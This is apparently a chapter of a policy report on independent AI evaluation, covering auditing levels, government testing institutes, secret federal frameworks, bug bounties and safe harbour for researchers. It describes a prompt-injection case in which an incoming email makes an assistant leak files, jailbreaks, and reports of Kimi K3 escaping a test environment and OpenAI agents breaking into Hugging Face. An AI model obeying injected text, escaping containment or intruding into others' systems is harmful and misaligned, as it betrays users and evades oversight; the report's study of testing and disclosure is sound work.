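- **AAL-1** was the peak of practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
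- **AAL-3** demands still more evidence and fewer assumptions, and covers more of the company's systems and processes. It isn't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. That isn't feasible yet either.

The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, so some of the people who would do the auditing helped argue for more of it. The scale is still useful because it separates the quality of an evaluator's work from how strong a conclusion their access allows.

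Transluce's pilot fits AAL-1. It examines one set of tests over six weeks, mostly through material that OpenAI selects, and doesn't assess the company as a whole. Access to an internal model and to safety case documents goes beyond what most evaluators have had, but to reach AAL-2, the pilot would need ways to confirm that OpenAI's selection was representative. If Transluce does excellent work and finds no problem, readers could conclude that OpenAI's alignment tests looked sound on the released models and transcripts Transluce could examine, but not that OpenAI has no deceptive model or that it runs those tests every time it should.

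*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from a developer, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. It calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The best evidence on whether payment and selection make much difference comes from a pollution study.

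### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories with a high potential for pollution to have a private auditor measure their emissions and waste water each year. The auditor reports to the state's pollution regulator. Originally, each factory chose its auditor and paid it directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

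They took 473 factories and randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system for two years. The rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the factory;
- other technicians returned to a random sample of factories soon afterwards and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check;
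- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in the air, but the true figure was about 59%. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would make a dirty factory look legal and still be believable.

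Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Many of them worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the difference can't have come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, presumably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report.

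The trial introduced random assignment, the central fee, the back-checks and the bonus together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A company that adopts only one of them may not get the full effect.

The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI. Gujarat's old system didn't need a rule making payment depend on a clean report, because an auditor who reported violations could expect to lose the customer. OpenAI's assurance that payment never depends on results therefore doesn't address the main problem. Transluce refuses payment, but evaluators of closed models still depend on the developer for access. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a longer assessment in early 2027 and haven't finalised the details. A critical report now could make those negotiations harder, even if neither side ever mentions it.

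The size of the effect in Gujarat doesn't transfer to AI evaluation. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, a legal limit for each pollutant and instruments that two people could use in the same way. Few organisations can assess a leading AI model, few companies build one, and no instrument measures deception. An evaluator chosen at random might lack the right skills or have just worked for the company's main rival. METR, Transluce and other evaluators also depend on a public reputation for candour, which a local pollution auditor may hardly have had, so they may have been more honest to begin with.

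The regulator also mattered, because it could fine a factory or shut it down over high pollution readings. Accurate reports therefore gave the owners a reason to clean up. An equally accurate report on an AI company may lead only to brief bad publicity.

In a reasonable adaptation, AI companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose from a list of qualified evaluators, excluding those with conflicts of interest. The body could set standard terms for access and redactions, so that evaluators didn't have to negotiate them with the company they were assessing. Back-checks would be harder than in Gujarat, because a second evaluator needs the same access as the first, but they needn't cover a whole assessment. For example, OpenAI could let someone test whether it fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in the summer, using the 61-page description of where to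 look that the evaluators already have.

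## Testing by government institutes

A government institute doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests, so it avoids the pressure that made Gujarat's auditors dishonest. But the two best-known institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to provide it. They also answer to politicians, who may care which findings are published.

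### How a test proceeds

To test a closed model, an institute first makes an agreement with the developer. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers.

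Next, the developer supplies the model. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, similar to the "helpful-only" models that a few private evaluators get.

CAISI's staff then run the tests, and experts from elsewhere in government may join them. CAISI convenes these experts in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose original members in 2024 included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The experts also give CAISI regular feedback.

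The developer receives the results privately. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a company can fix a weakness before release without the public learning of it.

The last step is to decide what to publish. In its announcement, NIST doesn't promise a public report on any test, and most tests seem not to have resulted in one.

An institute can test an open-weight model without needing the developer to sign an agreement or deliver the model. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the model on cloud processors, as any well-funded outsider could have done.

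### What only a state can test

ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, who says that testing for national security risks needs expertise "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. Microsoft had just signed agreements with both institutes, so it had a reason to praise them, but her claim is true for some questions.

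To check a developer's claim that its model gives no useful help with designing a nuclear weapon, a private evaluator can count how often the model refuses. But if the safeguards are off and the model answers, someone has to judge whether the answer is correct, and much of the knowledge needed for that is classified. The Department of Energy's weapons laboratories employ people who can judge the answers and write better questions. Some of those questions would have to stay secret because a precise question about a weapon reveals part of the answer.

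The same applies to some cyberattacks, because an intelligence agency may know of software flaws that nobody has made public and so can recognise when a model has found one. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, where officials can use this knowledge. An institute with five agreements can also test unreleased models from five competitors with the same questions, which none of the companies could do itself.

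Outsiders cannot repeat a classified test. If officials announced that a model had failed to answer their nuclear questions, readers could not find out how many questions there were, how hard they were, or how many attempts the model got. Even the developer may learn little more than the conclusion, unless some of its employees have security clearance.

### More than 40 evaluations

In its May 2026 announcement, NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced, unreleased models. NIST's list of CAISI news through mid-2026 includes four reports on a particular developer's models, and a fifth appeared in July.

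| Models | Published | By | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | November 2024 | US and UK institutes | Biology, hacking, software, safeguards |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | US and UK institutes | Biology, hacking, software |
| Several DeepSeek models | 2025 | CAISI | Performance, cost, security, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CAISI | Performance and cost |
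| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | US and UK institutes | Hacking (preliminary) |

The list may not be complete, so these are minimum figures. The share of evaluations with public reports is also unclear, because NIST's sentence about "more than 40 such evaluations" directly follows one about the agreements with developers and may refer only to tests under those agreements. If so, the DeepSeek reports don't count, because DeepSeek has no such agreement. That leaves two public reports from more than 40 evaluations, or less than 5%. If the total includes everything CAISI has tested, all four reports published by then count, which is still less than 10%.

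NIST doesn't define "evaluation" either. A hacking test and a biology test of one model might count as one evaluation or two, and a single report could cover more than one evaluation, so readers can't tell from the total how many models CAISI has examined. Someone who reads that the government has tested a company's models needs to know which version it tested and for which danger, but that information isn't public for most of the 40 evaluations.

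### Chinese models and American ones

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* is detailed enough for an outsider to repeat much of it. CAISI lists nine benchmarks with their scores, the type of processor, token budgets and statistical method. It used software from Inspect, the British institute's free harness, to run the tasks that require an agent. It chose its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't select the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to rule out a faulty set-up.

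DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI concluded that V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The gap with Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the test:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% |
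| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs; hidden) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; mostly hidden) | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek hadn't reported results for the last three tests, on which V4 does much worse. The company may have picked tests that suited its model, or the model may have seen public test questions in training. The last three tests might also measure skills V4 is weaker at. CAISI's figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but they show why it is worth having someone other than the developer choose the tests.

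To combine the nine results, CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI gave each of its five subject areas equal weight, so mathematics, where all these models score above 90%, counts as much as hacking. Different weights could make the estimated lag longer or shorter than eight months.

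This report covers V4's abilities thoroughly but contains little about safety. Only the hacking exercises deal directly with a dangerous capability, and CAISI reports no test of V4's safeguards. The 2024 reports on the two closed American models covered more dangers. Chinese open-weight models have therefore had more recent reports than American closed models, but not necessarily fuller ones on safety. The V4 report includes American models only for comparison, and those models were already on sale.

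The difference is partly practical, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. CAISI therefore needs no agreement with the company, has no confidential product details to protect and doesn't risk losing access by publishing bad results. But this can't explain all of it, because Sonnet and o1 were also closed, and the two governments still reported on them with the developers' cooperation.

The government's priorities have changed since then. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the renamed institute, CAISI, he complained in a statement from the U.S. Department of Commerce that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and official talking points and to publish the results where appropriate, as Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee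 on the Chinese Communist Party, points out in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. In NIST's 2025 announcement of the first DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick welcomed it as clear evidence that "American AI dominates".

None of this makes the DeepSeek scores wrong, and anyone with the necessary processors can rerun the public benchmarks. The politics are more likely to affect which models CAISI publishes reports on. Someone who read only CAISI's reports since 2025 would learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models and almost nothing about those of American ones, even if CAISI had found as many in both.

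Khanna also cites press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments and had removed documents about its testing agreements, and he asked Lutnick to justify both. His letter isn't proof, since it repeats press reports and comes from an opponent of the administration, but the instability at CAISI is documented. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, headed it for four days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna adds that CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its findings on censorship in Chinese models. The V4 report is consistent with that, since it covers only performance and cost.

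### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary agreements. It publishes a good deal about its methods and tools, but it may not publish a report on every model it tests.

The institute's July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, carried out with CAISI, names the model and gives a clear result. According to the passage Khanna quotes, Kimi K3 tried to write code that exploits software flaws and to carry out attacks, and its safeguards didn't stop it. This contradicts any claim that the safeguards reliably block such work, but it doesn't establish how often the attempts would succeed against a well-defended target. The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot had published the weights, so people outside government could investigate further. In August, according to Khanna, a researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached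 the open internet.

A May 2024 report is much less useful for checking a company's claims. The institute tested five publicly available language models, which it identified only by colours such as Red and Purple, and found that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). This was a useful warning about the industry as a whole, but it could neither support nor refute a particular company's claim that its model resisted jailbreaks, because customers couldn't tell whether that model was among the five. Leaving out the names may have made companies more willing to cooperate, but it also spared the weakest performer embarrassment.

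### The American framework of August 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a more formal route for testing American models before release. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began the nonprofit's lawsuit, agencies had 60 days to create a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a new model was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the government could have access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and selected "trusted partners" would also get the model early.

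A classified benchmark determines whether a model is covered. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with earlier rules based on computing power. Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much computing power a developer used, but they can't estimate a score on a secret test, so they can't check a developer's claim that its model isn't covered.

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), the tests assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that goes through them may not have been tested for other risks, such as helping with biological weapons or trying to deceive its operators. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the framework applies to certain models whose developers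 don't release their code. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending it to open models.

The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, but Mondaq expects participation to be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide within ninety minutes. The department first restored Mythos 5 only to trusted partners whose names it kept secret, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. After seeing this happen to a competitor, a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

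### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The administration didn't publish the framework. The official who announced its completion acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

On 7 August Protect Democracy requested the text from four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms, and under what legal authority. The request also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse set up in July for companies and agencies to share information about software flaws, but not the classified benchmark.

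The legal basis is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. An agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Protect Democracy also asked for expedited processing, which FOIA provides for urgent matters of public concern. It argued that each new model goes through the framework within weeks, so on the ordinary timetable, several more models would be released before the rules became public.

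ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Two of the other agencies didn't respond in time to the request for faster treatment, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked Protect Democracy to send the request again by another route. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal court in Washington. Two weeks later it narrowed the request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms for companies in GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records on legal authority.

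The agencies answered on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. They did supply an index of what they were withholding:

| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
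| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners, June to September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security information and Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 3 covers material that another law, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, keeps secret. Exemption 5 protects the government's internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. The index lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

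The grounds for withholding the emails are easier to accept than those for withholding the framework. The government says the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted, and a company could reasonably object to having its customers named. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, but in August an official described the framework as unclassified. The framework may have been classified afterwards, or the official may have been wrong, but the government needs to explain the discrepancy. The claim that the framework is an internal deliberation is also hard to reconcile with Protect Democracy's allegation that officials shared it with selected AI companies.

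The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the administration refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether the exemptions apply when it reported on the case on 6 November. A judge can inspect withheld records in private before deciding.

Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the public wouldn't learn how any model had performed, because the organisation asked for the rules and the names of the participants, not for test results. If a company announced that it had completed the federal review, a reader could still use the framework's seven pages to find out what the review required.

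### Britain loses its early look

The executive order gives the American government first access to new models. This affected Britain on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

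Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* says the request came from ONCD, the same office that later withheld the framework. A senior American official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The British test of Astra is consistent with that policy only if American officials had finished reviewing the model first.

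The United States has a legitimate reason to secure its own systems first, since a model good at finding software flaws could find them in American networks. But a review that takes up most of the time before release leaves Britain little or no time for its own tests, even if nobody means to exclude it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access. According to Reuters' account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the companies and Trump's representatives had not immediately responded to requests for comment, so the Telegraph's report is the only source for the reversal.

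If the report is right, the British institute lost access to the models and regained it within a few weeks because the White House changed its mind. The institute's expertise didn't change, and as far as anyone has said, neither did its agreements with the developers. A foreign government could interrupt the tests because the developers had no obligation to Britain to provide the models. If a system card from that autumn doesn't mention a British test, the company may have complied with the request, so the omission isn't a sign that the model was dangerous or that the company was hiding something.

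### For and against secrecy

The case for secret testing is strongest when it comes to hazardous details. If the government published the classified benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker would learn which abilities worry American officials most. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who criticises the framework's secrecy in The Daily Signal, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but objects to hiding how the programme works.

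Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold a whole report, because they usually justify removing only particular facts. It is fair to remove the trusted partners' names, for example, or a model's abilities until the model goes on sale.

A developer may also plausibly be less willing to lend the government a model without safeguards if it expects embarrassing findings to reach the press. The 2024 tests are a counterexample, because Anthropic and OpenAI both went on testing with CAISI, under renegotiated agreements, after the two governments published results on the companies' models.

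Because the results are secret, CAISI's "more than 40 evaluations" are the clearest example of a reassurance that nobody can test. The figure would be the same whether CAISI had found nothing alarming or had found serious problems in half the models and the developers had ignored them. A developer can mention federal testing in its publicity in either case.

Secrecy also makes political pressure hard to detect. If the government blocked CAISI from publishing assessments, as reported, the public can't tell whether it did so to keep dangerous information secret or to protect an American company. Requiring CAISI to publish at least a short notice of every test would make such interference easier to spot.

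Protect Democracy also points out that outside evaluators can't find out whether the federal framework tests for the kind of failure they are working on, such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They may therefore duplicate the government's work or leave a gap that they wrongly assume it has filled. By contrast, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the break-in within about six weeks, and METR and Redwood published their own analysis on the same day. The comparison is a little generous to OpenAI, because the victim had already made the attack public. But OpenAI's report does show that a company can describe a serious security failure in detail without publishing instructions for repeating it.

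Much of the disagreement would disappear if governments published the name and version of each model they tested, the dates of the test, the dangers it covered, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the developer fixed what the testers found. None of this would reveal any classified test questions. The 2024 reports on Sonnet and o1 also included results.

According to Faegre Drinker (2026), Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access to models with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties. But the agency gathers foreign intelligence and rarely explains its work in public, so unless the law also required it to publish something about its reviews, outsiders might learn no more from a mandatory test than from a voluntary one.

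## Reporting a flaw and getting it fixed

A government institute that finds a flaw in a model can report it under its agreement with the developer. Other testers have to find out who accepts reports and on what conditions. Where they report the flaw affects how soon users are protected from it and whether the public ever learns that a safety claim was wrong.

Suppose a developer claims that its AI assistant, which reads the user's email, won't send private files to strangers. A tester using their own accounts finds that certain text in an incoming message makes the assistant send such files in 12 of 20 attempts. If the assistant is an open-source project, the tester can post the flaw on its public issue tracker. If it is a closed product, they can write to the developer's private mailbox or use its bug bounty (reward programme). If their employer pays for the assistant, they can raise the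 flaw under its support contract.

The middle column of this table uses OpenAI's published terms for security flaws. Support contracts are mostly private and vary by client, so the last column gives only the general pattern.

| Stage | Public issue tracker | OpenAI's private channels | Support contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester reports the flaw | Everyone can read it at once, including attackers | OpenAI's security team learns of it | The client and the developer's support staff learn of it |
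| Someone replies | No deadline | OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within three business days | By whatever deadline the client negotiated |
| The developer works on a fix | Anyone can follow the discussion or propose a fix | OpenAI asks the tester to keep quiet and may inform partners | Other clients may hear nothing |
| The fix is ready | Anyone can read the changed code | OpenAI and the tester arrange a date for publication | The developer may tell other clients or just update the product |
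| Who can publish | Anyone, at any time | The tester, on the agreed date | Depends on the confidentiality clause |

Posting a flaw in public is the quickest way to warn users and get others to confirm it. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examines security problems that people reported on GitHub and the discussion site Reddit about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. After removing duplicates, it counts 521 instances of 59 types of weakness. The GitHub reports gave more detail than the Reddit posts about how the software worked. That detail helps the maintainers, but they may be too overworked to act on it quickly, and attackers can use it in the meantime.

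Open projects can also accept reports privately through GitHub, which is the better choice for a flaw that leaks people's files. By default, OpenAI also privately reports flaws it finds in other people's software and avoids public trackers, under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

Under the disclosure policy it had in April 2023, OpenAI told testers to report flaws in its systems within 24 hours and keep the details confidential until its security team authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. In a later policy, OpenAI (2025) asks testers to stay silent while it works on a fix and promises to arrange a publication date afterwards. Neither policy lets testers publish if OpenAI never fixes the flaw. For flaws it reports to other companies, OpenAI's outbound policy allows it to publish without the other company's consent if that company doesn't respond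 or doesn't act diligently.

A client with a support contract has more leverage and may get a quick fix, or at least advice on which features to switch off. But the contract may forbid the client's staff to discuss the flaw, so an employee who wants to warn the public should read the confidentiality clause before reporting anything.

### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI has paid outsiders for reporting security flaws since it launched its first bug bounty in April 2023 (Pringle, 2023). On 25 March 2026, it added a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The new program covers text from an attacker that hijacks someone else's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action, as in the invented case. It also covers agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary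 information, and ways around account restrictions.

To qualify under OpenAI's rule, a hijacking must work at least 50% of the time. The tester succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, or 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so OpenAI could rerun the test and get a rate below the threshold. The rule keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. A malicious message that worked on one assistant in ten would not qualify, yet if an attacker sent it to 10,000 people, about 1,000 of them would lose files.

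The public programme doesn't cover jailbreaks. If the tester had instead got the assistant to explain how to make a nerve agent, they would have had to apply for one of OpenAI's occasional private programmes. OpenAI has made one of these, the Bio Bounty Program, permanent and raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, which defeats the entire biosafety challenge set by the programme. The public programme may also reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix it.

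Many other companies exclude jailbreaks too. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. It found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. All nine policies that mentioned improper access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them.

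The reasons in Google's policy were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI's policy said some such problems "cannot be fixed directly". The limit to one session is a fair reason when someone makes a chatbot swear, but a weak one when the answer helps them hurt other people. The difficulty of a complete fix is a reason not to promise one, but a company could still record the report. System cards often claim that a model refuses dangerous requests, and a tester who finds a counterexample has few official places to report it.

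### Safe harbour

Testers who look for such counterexamples can also lose their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator copied existing pictures. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars because the company didn't refund the suspended ones.

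They asked companies to make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's disclosure policy. In the United States, this would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which concerns unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which concerns getting around technical locks. The company would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and to restore any suspended by mistake.

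Several companies already had legal safe harbours for security research, such as looking for ways into other people's accounts, but these didn't cover most research on dangerous answers from AI models. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and Kapoor's group objected that this let a company withdraw its protection from a researcher whose results embarrassed it.

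Criminals could claim to be researchers. The group has a good answer for lawsuits, because a court can check afterwards whether someone reported the flaw promptly, kept the details secret for the agreed time (usually 90 days) and left other people's data alone, and a criminal would fail that test. Account suspensions are harder to handle, because a monitoring system that detects a question about nerve agents has to react immediately, and the question looks the same whoever asks it. The group suggests that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and give them traceable access, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals. They acknowledge that a company might accept only a few partners or exclude its critics.

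Neither promise protects a researcher from criminal charges. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy wasn't written for tests of what a chatbot will say. Material such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse can be illegal to make or possess even as evidence of a flaw, and a company can't waive that law.

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

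Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Together, that is about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, and some of those clauses may cover only ordinary security research. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for testing AI systems. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as security. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

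A safe harbour can also limit a tester's ability to put pressure on the developer. OpenAI's 2023 policy withheld protection from anyone who reported a flaw "under threat of full disclosure". The clause is aimed at extortion, but it might also deny protection to a tester who writes "I will publish in 90 days whether or not you have fixed this". Setting such a deadline is normal practice in computer security.

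### One report for several developers

If the email flaw also affects other companies' assistants, the tester has to tell each company, because developers rarely seem to pass reports to competitors. Read literally, OpenAI's confidentiality rule would even stop the tester from sharing the details with a competitor, though the tester could look for the same flaw in the competitor's product and report it separately.

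*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and nine had a route to public disclosure. The forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, which covers attacks on any company's AI. Most forms didn't ask for everything a developer needs to reproduce the problem, such as the exact version and whether the tester used the website or the programming interface. Only two asked whether the flaw was already public.

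FLARE-AI is the group's own free form. It builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper led by Longpre, which informed the decision to accept every kind of flaw, including those that security programmes turn away. The form first asks whether anyone has been harmed, whether a malicious person could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the tester to the proper authorities. Otherwise it requires six fields, offers more if relevant, and produces a report that both people and software can read. The tester can keep the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

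OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the form's design, and several of the organisations consulted have agreed to connect their systems to it. The group tried early versions with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws they had found. It hasn't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form gets reports to the right people, but it doesn't oblige a developer to act on them.

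### Anderson's argument about secrecy

All this assumes that outsiders who find flaws help make a system safer. Companies sometimes argue that openness mostly helps attackers. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that under certain ideal conditions, openness makes a system neither more nor less secure.

He starts with how testing improves software. Testers find the most obvious flaws first and fix them, so each further flaw takes longer to find. If flaw *i* turns up at a rate Eᵢ, the chance that it is still there after testing time *t* is e^(−Eᵢt). In a large system with many flaws, the failure rate from everything that remains is roughly

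E ≈ K/t,

where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the testing time halves the failure rate.

Suppose K is 50 and testers have worked on an open system for 10,000 hours. The failure rate is 50/10,000, or 0.005 per hour, so an attacker needs about 200 hours to find a flaw. Now suppose the system is closed, and this makes every flaw ten times harder to find. The testers' 10,000 hours achieve only as much as 1,000 hours would have achieved on the open system. That leaves more flaws, enough for an attacker with open access to find one every 20 hours. But the attacker doesn't have open access either and works ten times more slowly, so it takes 200 hours again. If λ is the factor by which secrecy slows people down, the failure rate is

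(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t,

and λ cancels.

The result changes if secrecy affects the two sides differently:

| Who can see inside the system | Equivalent hours of open testing | Attacker's time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 200 hours |
| Neither testers nor attackers | 1,000 | 200 hours |
| Only the testers | 10,000 | 2,000 hours |
| Only the attackers, after a leak | 1,000 | 20 hours |

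The third row is the best case for a closed system, and it resembles a developer whose own staff test the model with full access. Anderson replies that outsiders soon do far more testing than the staff. If outsiders add a million hours, ten times less effective because they can't see inside, the total with the staff's work is equivalent to 110,000 open hours. An attacker then needs 22,000 hours to find a flaw, compared with 20,200 if the system had been open throughout, so secrecy's advantage has shrunk from tenfold to about 9%.

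That reply holds only if the outsiders report what they find and the developer fixes it. If a developer has no reporting channel, or rejects reports about a whole class of flaws, the outsiders' million hours barely count as testing, and attackers can still use whatever they discover.

Some people took the argument to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalled the consternation this caused. He had meant the ideal case as a starting point for finding out what makes real systems differ. His 2002 paper discusses several things that do:

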